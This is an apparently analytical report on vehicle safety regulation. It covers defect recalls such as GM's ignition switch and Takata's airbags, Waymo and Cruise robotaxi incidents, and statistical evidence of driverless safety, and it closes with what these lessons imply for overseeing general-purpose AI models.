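In 2002 a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. The company put it in the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. That shut off the engine, the power steering and the airbags, so a driver who lost control as a result could crash without working airbags.

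GM's engineers knew by 2005 that the cars could stall this way, but they treated it as an inconvenience. One proposed fix would have cost about 90 cents per car, plus $400,000 for tooling, and saved 10 to 15 cents per car in warranty repairs. GM rejected it and told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. Even for all 2.6 million cars GM eventually recalled, the fix would have cost about $2.7 million, less than the $3.0 million value the Department of Transportation then placed on preventing one death. But the engineers hadn't connected the stalling with the airbags, so they didn't include deaths when they compared the fix's costs and benefits.

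In 2006 the engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. GM's investigators later struggled to explain why newer Cobalts didn't have the problem, because the records showed no change to the switch. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, took old and new switches apart and found the difference. GM began its recall in February 2014, about nine years after rejecting the fix. A fund it set up eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

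NHTSA could have caught the fault in 2007. The head of its screening division proposed an investigation of airbags that hadn't inflated in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. A panel decided that the rate didn't stand out from that of similar cars. The agency also had a report from a Wisconsin state trooper who had investigated a Cobalt crash that killed two teenagers and linked the failed airbags to the position of the key. NHTSA's staff didn't understand that turning the key could disable the airbags, so they didn't follow up his explanation. They looked at the cars again in 2010 and still saw no trend.

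The early-warning data didn't help much either. A later audit, described in National Law Review, found that manufacturers had to sort reports into 24 broad categories and often put similar problems in different ones. A report of a car that stalled and then crashed without its airbags deploying could reasonably go under the engine, the electrical system or the airbags. NHTSA also didn't consistently estimate how many reports to expect from cars with no defect, so it couldn't tell a real pattern from chance.

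### Takata's airbags

The Japanese company Takata made airbag inflators that used ammonium nitrate, a chemical that can break down after years of heat and humidity. The degraded chemical burns too fast, bursting the metal inflator and spraying fragments at the driver or passenger. One ruptured in a Honda in 2004, but Honda and Takata treated it as an isolated case. Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in 2008. After a teenager in Oklahoma died in 2009, Honda recalled many more, and NHTSA asked why the first recall had not included them. The agency accepted the companies' answers and closed its inquiry in 2010.

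Takata didn't admit until 2015 that its airbag inflators were defective across the industry. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud for repeatedly falsifying test data, and 17 manufacturers had Takata recalls under way that year, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018). The recalls grew to about 67 million inflators in the United States, where ruptures have killed at least 28 people. This was an industry-wide common-cause failure, since a driver who switched from a Honda to a BMW might get another Takata inflator. Each carmaker also saw only the ruptures in its own cars, which made the pattern harder to spot.

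No supplier could make tens of millions of replacements at once, so NHTSA set a schedule that gave priority to older cars in hot, humid places. Carmakers tried text messages, home visits and mobile repairs. Interviews showed that many owners had misunderstood the letters and thought the airbag might fail to inflate. Words like "kill" and "explode" worked better than "defective". Letters from state motor vehicle departments raised repair rates to two or three times what carmakers' notices achieved alone.

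Even so, several million cars still had the old Takata inflators in the mid-2020s, more than fifteen years after the first recall. Some of the cars were up to 20 years old when they were recalled, and manufacturers classed as many as 30% of vehicles in some groups as unreachable. Among recalls from 2010 to 2022, Mercedes-Benz had repaired 12.2% of the cars in its Takata recalls after five quarters, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls.

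### Ford's fuel-leak memo

The best-known story about a carmaker putting a price on life concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when the car was hit from behind. Ford did calculate that an $11 repair would cost more than paying for burn victims, but the calculation wasn't about whether to repair the Pinto. The usual version of the story wrongly presents it as Ford's reason for leaving the car as it was.

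Two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, wrote the memo in 1973, three years after the Pinto went on sale. NHTSA was considering a rule to limit fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, and Ford wanted to persuade the agency that the rule would cost too much. The memo covers a year's sales of cars and light trucks by every manufacturer and concerns rollovers, not rear-end crashes.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
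|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

Ford took the $200,000 figure from NHTSA's 1972 estimate of what a road death costs society. Most of it was lost future earnings, the measure that agencies used before the VSL. In today's money it is about $1.5 million, roughly a tenth of the current VSL.

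The result depended on the value assigned to each death. The rule would have broken even at about $690,000 per death, or $5 million in today's money. At $14.2 million per death, preventing the 180 deaths alone would be worth $2.6 billion, against a cost of about $1 billion in today's prices. Ford weighed costs against benefits, as regulators now do for every major rule, but used a value per death that most economists would now consider far too low. NHTSA adopted a rollover test despite Ford's analysis.

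The memo became part of the Pinto story in 1977, when *Mother Jones* published it in an article about the car. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, describes the confusion. But correcting the story doesn't clear Ford. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a lawsuit by a badly burned teenager and the family of the driver who died, the judge kept the memo out of the trial. The jury still saw evidence that Ford's crash tests had shown the danger and that managers had put off cheap improvements to save money. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages in 1978, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford recalled 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars that year.

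A regulator and a carmaker can reach opposite conclusions about the same repair because they measure its benefit differently. Suppose a part costs $11 on each of a million cars and would prevent two deaths. A regulator compares the $11 million cost with a benefit of $28.4 million and wants the part fitted. A carmaker that cares only about profit compares the $11 million with what the deaths would cost the company. If it expects to pay $5 million for each death but thinks only half the families will sue and win, its expected cost is $5 million, and it leaves the part out. Raising the value of a statistical life (VSL) would strengthen the case for a rule but wouldn't change the carmaker's calculation.

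### Lawsuits and crash ratings

Product liability, the law that lets people sue over defective goods, brings the carmaker's costs closer to society's. GM paid about $595 million to victims through its fund, a $35 million civil penalty and $900 million to settle a criminal case. The total is $12.3 million for each death claim the fund accepted, although some of the money went to the injured. That exceeds the value of a statistical life at the time, which was roughly $9 million.

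A company will take such a cost seriously only if it expects someone to find the defect. If GM had put the chance of discovery at one in three, the expected cost would have been about $4 million per death. Courts award punitive damages partly to make up for the cases that nobody discovers. Lawsuits also helped uncover this defect, because the Melton family could demand GM's documents and had good reason to pay an engineer to study the switch. But companies often settle in secret, so the next victim's family may learn nothing from the last case. Airliner crashes lead to lawsuits too, but investigators don't depend on them to find the cause.

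Crash-test ratings put pressure on carmakers before anyone gets hurt. NHTSA gives new models up to five stars, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety runs tests that go beyond federal standards. In 2012 the institute began testing crashes in which only the front corner of the car hit a barrier. Just 3 of the first 11 luxury models did well, and carmakers soon strengthened their designs without being legally required to. Airline passengers have no comparable ratings. But the tests use new cars in a few standard crashes, so they wouldn't have found an ignition switch that slipped under the weight of a heavy key ring or an airbag propellant that broke down after years of heat and humidity.

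### Repairs by software

Carmakers can now fix some faults by sending new software to the car. In 2025, recalls carried out wholly or partly this way covered 4.4 million vehicles, about 15% of all vehicles recalled that year. The owner doesn't have to visit a dealer, and the carmaker doesn't need the owner's correct postal address.

Faster repair can save lives. Suppose a fault kills one person a month. If dealers steadily repair 65% of the cars over 15 months, about ten people die in that time, and the fault still kills about one person every three months in the remaining cars. If a software update reaches 95% of the cars within a month, about one person dies over the same 15 months. But GM took nine years to recall its switch, so finding a fault several years sooner can do much more good than repairing it a year faster.

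Software may make that search harder. An engineer can take apart a worn switch after a crash, but a programming error may leave no trace unless the car recorded the right data. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2016) warned that complex electronics and software were making NHTSA's job more difficult. Connected cars send their makers far more information than warranty claims did, but NHTSA sees only what it requires or asks them to share.

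A software update may not fix the fault even after it is installed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to make Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, check more strictly that drivers were paying attention. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was good enough, citing 20 crashes in cars that had received it. An update can also create a fault, as in October 2025, when one made some Jeep Wrangler hybrids lose power on the road. A bad update can reach every car of a model overnight, whereas a mechanic's mistake affects one car. NHTSA therefore puts recalls fixed by over-the-air updates in its high-risk group for monitoring, along with airbag recalls.

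### Why owners can ignore a recall

An airline can't legally keep flying an aircraft after missing an airworthiness directive's deadline, but a car owner can usually ignore a recall notice and keep driving. Companies can't sell new cars or rent out cars with unrepaired recalls, but dealers may sell used cars without making the repairs.

Ignoring a recall is sometimes reasonable. If a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the owner, the repair is worth about $14 at the Department's VSL, which is less than a morning off work costs. In the worst group of Takata inflators, fitted to some 2001–2003 Hondas and Acuras, tests suggested that up to half could rupture when the airbag went off. If such a car has a 1% chance of a crash that sets off the airbag, and one rupture in ten kills, the risk of death is 1 in 2,000 and the repair is worth $7,100. The 1% and the one in ten are guesses,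 but no plausible figures would make the two repairs close in value. Owners can't easily tell which recall is the more serious, because NHTSA doesn't rank recalls by risk and both letters are marked as an important safety recall.

People usually defend the lighter system for cars by saying that nobody could inspect nearly 290 million vehicles the way airlines inspect a few thousand planes. That is a good argument against copying aviation's inspections. At $50 a car, a yearly check would cost about $14.5 billion and would have to prevent more than 1,000 deaths a year to be worth the money. A NHTSA survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007 found that a vehicle fault was the critical reason for only about 2% of them. The same share of deaths in 2025 would be around 730. The survey looked at what set off each crash, so it would miss an airbag that failed afterwards, but even perfect inspections would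 probably not prevent enough deaths to justify their cost.

To enforce recalls without inspecting every car, a state can check a database for unrepaired recalls when an owner renews a car's registration. Germany can withdraw the registration of an unrepaired car. Australia temporarily refused to register cars with Takata inflators and reached a completion rate of 99.9%. NHTSA worries that a similar ban in the United States would most hurt poorer people, who tend to own older cars and may have no other way to get to work. This objection is serious for a ban on every recalled car, but much weaker if the ban covers only the deadliest defects and owners get a free loan car during the repair.

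So far the federal government has only paid for reminders to owners. Four states with NHTSA grants notified owners of 9.5 million unrepaired recalls when the owners registered their cars, and owners had nearly 2 million of them fixed. California, one of the four, refuses to renew a car's registration if it has certain unrepaired emissions recalls, but it has no general rule like this for safety recalls.

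## Driverless cars under automotive rules

Federal law covers the car and state law covers its driver. A driverless car doesn't fit this division, because the company that writes its software also does the driving.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provides more than 95% of US robotaxi rides, according to Issues in Science and Technology. It owns and maintains its cars and decides where they go. In aviation, the manufacturer, the airline, the pilots and the mechanics can catch each other's mistakes. Waymo does nearly all of those jobs itself, though other companies build the basic cars.

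Cars in a driverless fleet also share faults. If Waymo's software misreads a row of traffic cones, the next Waymo to arrive will probably make the same mistake, whereas when one person misreads the cones, other drivers may still read them correctly. The cars can share other weaknesses too, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former NHTSA safety adviser, describes 20 Cruise robotaxis that blocked traffic together after losing contact with their remote operators.

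Passengers in a robotaxi have no more control than passengers on an airliner, so they may expect a similar level of safety. That level could be cheaper to reach in robotaxis than in ordinary cars, because a new part costs money for every car that gets it, while a software fix costs almost the same for 4,000 cars as for 4 million. If preventing a death is valued at $14.2 million, a $10 million fix is worthwhile if it prevents one. A regulator could also supervise a handful of companies far more closely than it could supervise human drivers.

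### What US rules require

Driverless cars must meet the same federal standards for brakes, lights and crash protection as other cars. *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Owens, 2025) points out that none of those standards covers how well the software drives. Owens, a former acting administrator of NHTSA, is now the chief legal officer of Nuro, a driverless-car developer.

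Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It publishes the reports, but they are hard to interpret because human drivers don't file comparable ones. Companies also don't have to report near misses under the rule.

Cars without steering wheels or pedals can't meet some of the older standards, so their makers need an exemption. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA gave one to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. According to the magazine Reason, it lasts two years, covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year and is the first for a commercial driverless service. An exemption is the closest federal equivalent to the FAA's approval of a design, because NHTSA can attach conditions to it and withdraw it later. Waymo never needed one because its cars kept their steering wheels and pedals. The need for an exemption depends on the car's controls and has little to do with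 how well its software drives.

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that no human will drive. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) explains that these cars would still have to stop within the same distances. The change makes sense, since nobody would use the pedal. But as NHTSA removes outdated requirements, fewer companies will need exemptions, so NHTSA will have fewer chances to set conditions before cars go into service.

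NHTSA plans to fill this gap with a rule on driving behavior (RIN 2127-AM99). The Office of Management and Budget lists the rule at the earliest stage, and the first request for comments is scheduled for October 2026. NHTSA would identify skills that a driverless car needs and write repeatable tests for them. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy for automated vehicles also includes federal safety standards (Lockridge, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, 2026).

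For now, states impose the strictest checks on driving. California issues permits in stages, first for testing with a person at the wheel, then for testing without one, and finally for commercial service. Companies have to submit evidence of safety, and the state can restrict or suspend a permit.

### Approval in Britain and Europe

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorize a car before anyone uses it in self-driving mode. The car must drive as safely as a careful and competent human, and a named company is responsible for how it drives. The act also creates inspectors who, much like the NTSB, investigate incidents to prevent more of them and don't assign blame. The government planned to have the full system in place in late 2027.

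Germany introduced its own approval rules for driverless cars in 2022, and the European Union followed soon after. Owens notes that the European rules still sharply limit how many vehicles can be approved, and blames slow approval systems for holding back development abroad. Most early testing happened in the United States, which fits that explanation, but American companies also had more money to spend on it.

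### Cruise's crash and its report

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software didn't detect that she was trapped underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet.

Pulling over is usually right after a crash, and being able to stop at the roadside is one reason cars need fewer backup systems than aircraft. In this case, pulling over made the injury worse because the software had misidentified what the car had hit.

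Cruise then sent regulators a crash report that left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permit, the company's chief executive resigned, and its owner, General Motors, eventually closed the business. NHTSA also fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports. Like Boeing's regulators, NHTSA depended on the company for the facts, but Cruise's cameras had recorded the crash, which made the omission easier to expose.

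### Waymo and school buses

Waymo designed its software to keep out of the way of buses and emergency vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus with flashing lights sometimes drove on because the software classified the car as blocking the bus.

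NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its driverless cars stopped for a bus, then steered around the front of it. The car passed close to children getting off and continued past the bus's extended stop sign.

Waymo found the cause of the fault in October and had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, eight weeks after the first incident it knew of. It filed the formal recall in December. Recalls of ordinary cars are usually much slower and leave many cars unrepaired. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

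But Waymo's software update may not have stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had made the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had counted 19 incidents in total and wanted Waymo to stop driving when children were traveling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email to Waymo, NHTSA's Topka asked whether the company had done so or planned to, but didn't order it to.

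The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026 (School Bus Fleet, *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation*, 2026). NHTSA began a formal review of the repair only in November, a year after Waymo installed it. Most of the incidents under review happened after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Later updates may have solved the problem, though schools were closed for part of that time.

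Waymo also said that its cars now handled school buses better than people do. That is plausible, because surveys of bus drivers suggest that Americans illegally pass stopped buses tens of millions of times a year. The August update is still worrying, because it broke something that had worked. Waymo could release it without outside approval, whereas an aircraft manufacturer needs approval from the FAA, or from staff acting for the agency, before it changes flight-control software.

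### Closed freeway lanes

On April 19, 2026, Waymos in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones five times. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

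Waymo restricted its freeway driving, updated 3,871 cars in June, and began returning to freeways on June 25. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the fault came back, with eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9. The next day a Waymo used the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic on a freeway.

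These incidents show how faults cluster in a fleet. Of the 24 closed-lane incidents in these accounts, 15 happened on three days. None of the 11 in the fall caused a collision or injury, but several cars making the same mistake at one site could endanger a whole road crew.

California acted quickly, banning Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11 and citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It imposed the ban by changing Waymo's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then voluntarily stopped using freeways everywhere else. California's power to restrict a permit is similar to the FAA's power to ground aircraft, but it applies only within the state.

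At the end of November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over the closed lanes. It has no final repair yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. It also recalled the same cars for failing to stay stopped when police signaled by hand, a fault it had already fixed. In May it had recalled cars that might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

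### Whether companies learn from each other's faults

Cruise's recall after the dragging applied only to Cruise. No rule required Waymo to check whether its cars might also pull over with something caught underneath or in front of them. Eight months later, a Waymo hit a metal barrier, which hooked onto the car. The Waymo kept moving and scraped five parked vehicles. In an essay in the same magazine, Bauranov also cites later reports of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

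The public can't tell from these cases whether Waymo ignored Cruise's crash, because Waymo didn't have to tell anyone what it had tested. Its engineers may have tested for a trapped person but not a trapped barrier, and the two companies' software could have failed for different reasons. In aviation, by contrast, after the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, every operator of the affected design must show that it has dealt with the problem.

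Driverless cars have also interfered with emergency crews. IEEE Spectrum described Cruise cars driving through firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines, and noted that Waymo had similar trouble. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation urged all developers to stop this interference, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, but the warning wasn't binding. Four months later Waymo had to recall its fleet over police hand signals.

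### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Suppose a driverless fleet has the same death rate as US roads overall, 1.1 per 100 million miles. The chance that it drives m miles without a death is:

e^(−1.1 × m ÷ 100 million)

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death. A company whose fleet drives that far without one can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation in 2016. The required distance is longer if anyone dies or if the company wants to make a stronger claim.

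| Claim about the death rate | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with two deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers | 272 million | 572 million |
| Half the human rate | 545 million | 1.1 billion |
| A tenth of the human rate | 2.7 billion | 5.7 billion |

Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, with two deaths. That rate of 1.0 per 100 million miles is slightly below the human rate, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 3.6. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about a ninth of the human rate to three times it. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two deaths or fewer over the same distance about 62% of the time.

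The comparison also has problems that more miles won't solve. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts that death once, but a company counts it whenever one of its cars was involved. Fatal crashes involve about 1.5 vehicles on average, so a fairer human rate would be about 1.6. The company's count also includes deaths its cars didn't cause. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. On the other hand, Waymo avoids snow and most rural roads, and rural roads are especially deadly for human drivers.

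Another problem is that the software keeps changing, so a good record is weaker evidence about future versions than about past ones. Waymo took about seven months to go from 100 million to 200 million miles. At that pace, 272 million miles would take 19 months, and Waymo would release many new versions in that time. A single update introduced the school-bus fault after Waymo had driven 100 million miles.

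### What injury crashes show

Crashes injure more than 60 people for every one they kill, so injury counts provide useful evidence much sooner than death counts. By the same calculation, a fleet that injured nobody would need to drive fewer than 5 million miles to show that its injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

In December 2025, Waymo claimed to have twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). By September 2026, it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

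The first of those figures matches a 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers, which found 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. They compared Waymo with human drivers on ordinary streets in the same cities, adjusting for where its cars drove. They raised the human crash figure to allow for injuries that nobody reported to the police.

In an earlier study of insurance claims, Waymo and Swiss Re, an insurer that works with it, found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with 26 expected from human drivers. With so few claims, the size of the reduction is somewhat uncertain, but even the cautious end of the 95% interval is a 72% reduction. Insurance claims also take account of who was at fault. The reduction was still about 90% when the researchers compared Waymo only with people driving recent models.

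Waymo helped produce both studies, so independent researchers should check them with full access to its data. Still, the results would have to be badly wrong for Waymo's cars to be no safer than average drivers on city streets. The studies provide less evidence about freeways, where Waymo had barely begun carrying the public. They also compare Waymo's cars with all drivers, including drunk ones, so the cars' advantage over sober, careful drivers would be smaller.

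### What delay costs

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, rules that slow their spread will lead to more deaths. Owens notes that speeding, alcohol or an unfastened seat belt played a part in at least 45% of road deaths in 2020. A driverless car can't have a drunk driver, and a company can stop it from speeding. Another RAND study, from 2017, found that allowing driverless cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives over several decades than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

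The harm from a delay depends on what the rule delays. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo was driving about 170 million miles a year. Human drivers would have caused about two deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars never killed anyone, stopping them all for a year would lead to about two more deaths and 115 more injuries. Keeping them off freeways for a few months would do far less harm.

Slowing the whole industry could cost much more. If driverless cars eventually did half of all US driving, at half the death rate of human driving, they would save about 9,000 lives a year. A rule that delayed their growth by a year would eventually lead to about 9,000 more deaths, a loss of $129 billion at the current value of a statistical life.

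A bad crash can cause delay too. Cruise didn't survive its crash, and Owens accepts that one developer's mistakes can damage the whole industry. Suppose a disaster would set driverless cars back by two years. A safety check that took a month would then be worth the delay if it cut the chance of that disaster by about 4 percentage points, while a check that took a year would have to cut it by 50 points. The argument from delay is therefore a strong objection to an approval process that takes years, but a weak one to a short pause to confirm that a repair works.

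The Department of Transportation doesn't apply this argument consistently. It wants to speed up driverless cars while giving carmakers two more years to fit better automatic braking. A safety group called this combination "particularly confounding" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

### Orders that cover every company

Bauranov wants Congress to let NHTSA issue safety directives to every driverless-car company at once. A directive would describe the unsafe behavior and set a deadline, and each company would choose its own repair and prove that it worked. After the Cruise crash, for example, NHTSA could have ordered every company to show that its cars would stay still with a person underneath.

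Waymo provides nearly all the rides, so orders to other companies wouldn't have prevented many of the past year's incidents. In most of them, Waymo's cars repeated faults that the company had already tried to repair. The requirement to prove that a repair works would have helped more, because NHTSA could have asked for evidence before Waymo went back to freeways in June. Orders to the whole industry will matter more as Zoox, Tesla and others grow.

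Bauranov would also make companies report near misses, including sensor failures, emergency braking and cases where a remote operator takes over. The school-bus incidents weren't crashes, so the current order didn't require Waymo to report them. But reports help only if someone acts on them, which the FAA failed to do near Reagan National. NHTSA also has fewer staff to read them now. The agency would probably learn more from a short list of serious events, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane, than from a report every time a car braked hard.

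### Ten times safer than people

Families for Safe Streets, a group that supports crash victims, thinks "safer than humans" is too low a standard. Its proposal, in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, would require driverless cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than them in any condition where the cars operate, such as at night or on freeways. Companies would move from simulation to supervised road tests, and could deploy at full scale only after meeting the standard. Regulators could suspend a company for repeated traffic violations even if nobody had been hurt. An industry-funded pool would automatically compensate victims up to a limit.

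Waymo's injury figures would pass the tenfold test, but its death figures, taken at face value, would not. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have only about a 2% chance of two or more deaths in 200 million miles. This is a harsh reading of two deaths, given the problems with the comparison, but it shows that the result depends on which harm the regulator counts.

Regulators can't use deaths as the test for approving driverless cars. A company would need at least 2.7 billion miles to prove a tenfold improvement over human drivers, and it can't drive that far without deploying its cars widely. Regulators could use injuries instead, but requiring a tenfold improvement would keep out a car that was five times safer than human drivers. If such cars replaced them for 1% of US driving, they would save about 290 lives a year.

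The rule against being worse in any setting has a better justification, because a good average can hide a dangerous weakness. But applying it requires careful statistics. If regulators tested 20 kinds of driving separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fleet that deserved to pass every test would have a 64% chance of failing at least one. The freeway incidents also injured nobody, so injury rates alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. Acting on repeated violations, as the group proposed, would have caught it.

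### A national test for driving

Owens would keep self-certification and add federal driving tests. NHTSA would first test cars on empty roads, checking that they stay in their lane and obey signs, and then add other traffic. Manufacturers would certify their cars only for the conditions they chose, such as highways in dry weather. NHTSA could vary the layout of a junction or the position of a pedestrian to keep manufacturers from tailoring software to the test, as Volkswagen did with software that recognized emissions tests. Companies could also share unusual situations in a common library, which would be used to test every company's cars.

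This library has much the same purpose as Bauranov's directives, but companies could decline to use it. A company with more experience than its rivals may not want to share its hardest cases. Owens also works for a developer, which would benefit from clear rules and easy entry to the market, though the essay gives only personal views.

Owens expects the first full set of standards to take about a decade, much longer than Morrison's target. Companies would probably start preparing for the tests before the standards were finished, as carmakers did before NHTSA required stability control. But the standards would cover only common situations and leave rare ones to recalls. Owens's list of basic skills includes handling traffic cones and school zones, so tests might have caught some of Waymo's faults.

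A bigger weakness is that manufacturers certify a car when it is new, but Waymo's school-bus fault came from a later software update. Federal law forbids companies from knowingly disabling required safety features, but that wouldn't cover an update with effects the engineers didn't expect. NHTSA would need to make companies repeat the tests before each major software release. Waymo could do much of this testing in simulation and wouldn't have to recall any cars to a dealer.

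A national standard could also weaken state oversight. Federal vehicle standards override state rules on the same subject, and companies would welcome one set of requirements instead of 50. But California used its permit power to take Waymo off the state's freeways in November. If a federal law replaced such permits without giving NHTSA a similar power to suspend service, regulators would have to rely on investigations, and NHTSA took a year to open its review of the school-bus repair.

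## What carries over to the oversight of general-purpose AI

Engineers who add autonomy to a car or an airliner work under the existing rules for that vehicle. Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, call this path dependence, meaning that regulators and companies keep the system they have because changing it is costly, even if another would work better. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, have no such system. One company trains a model, and millions of people use it for work as different as drafting contracts and finding security flaws.

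Aviation's safeguards work under conditions that took decades to create. General-purpose AI meets only some of them.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Whether general-purpose AI meets the need |
|---|---|---|
| Public value of harm | Small risks of known size | For some everyday harms, but not for catastrophes |
| Approval before use | A stable design, a defined purpose and tests to pass | Each version is stable, but its uses are open-ended |
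| Redundancy | Safeguards that fail independently | Only where developers combine different kinds of safeguard |
| Incident reporting | Known failure types and a measure of exposure | Some failure types are known, but there is no agreed measure of exposure |
| Independent investigation | A legal right to evidence | Partly in the EU, but no US body has the NTSB's powers over AI |
| Fleet-wide correction | Control of every copy, and a regulator who can order a fix | Developers control the copies they host, but not the ones people download |

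### Pricing a catastrophe

For ordinary harms, such as deaths from bad medical advice, the value of a statistical life (VSL) works much as it does for cars, once someone has counted the deaths. But VSL can't value the loss of a whole population, because it prices small changes in risk. Multiplying $14.2 million by 340 million Americans gives $4.8 quadrillion, which is about 150 times what the country produces in a year and more than anyone could pay. The wage studies behind VSL also describe workers who accept a little more danger while their families and everything else carry on as before.

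Analysts can still apply VSL to a small cut in the chance of a catastrophe, but they have to know the size of the cut. If a safeguard lowers every American's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, it is worth $142 a person, or $48 billion in total. If they know only that a safeguard would remove a tenth of the yearly risk of a disaster that killed everyone in the country, they can't calculate its value without an estimate of that risk.

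| Yearly chance of the disaster | Cut in each person's risk | Value of the safeguard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $483 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | $4.8 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | $48 million |

No accident record can show which row is right. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, so these answers mostly show that many researchers take the risk seriously.

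One reply is that a rough public estimate is better than an unstated one. A government that rejects a safeguard costing $4.8 billion a year is acting as though the safeguard would cut each American's risk by less than 1 in a million, whether or not any official has written that down. If officials published the estimate, others could challenge it.

Officials might choose an estimate of AI risk that supports the decision they want, then treat it as a measurement. The FAA's limit on the chance of a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour, is a useful precedent because it relies on rough estimates and the FAA pairs it with a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. A public estimate of AI risk would probably do more good than harm if regulators paired it with rules that didn't depend on it.

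### How the FAA treats learned software

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A manufacturer can show that a learned system is safe before it flies. It can use flight data to train a better version, but it has to show that the new version is safe too. A learning system changes too often for anyone to approve each version, so the FAA would have to approve the way it learns, which the agency still treats as a research topic.

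The usual method of approval, in which engineers trace code back to written requirements, does not work for learned software. A neural network's behavior comes from thousands or more numerical weights that nobody wrote, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Test coverage also becomes meaningless. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

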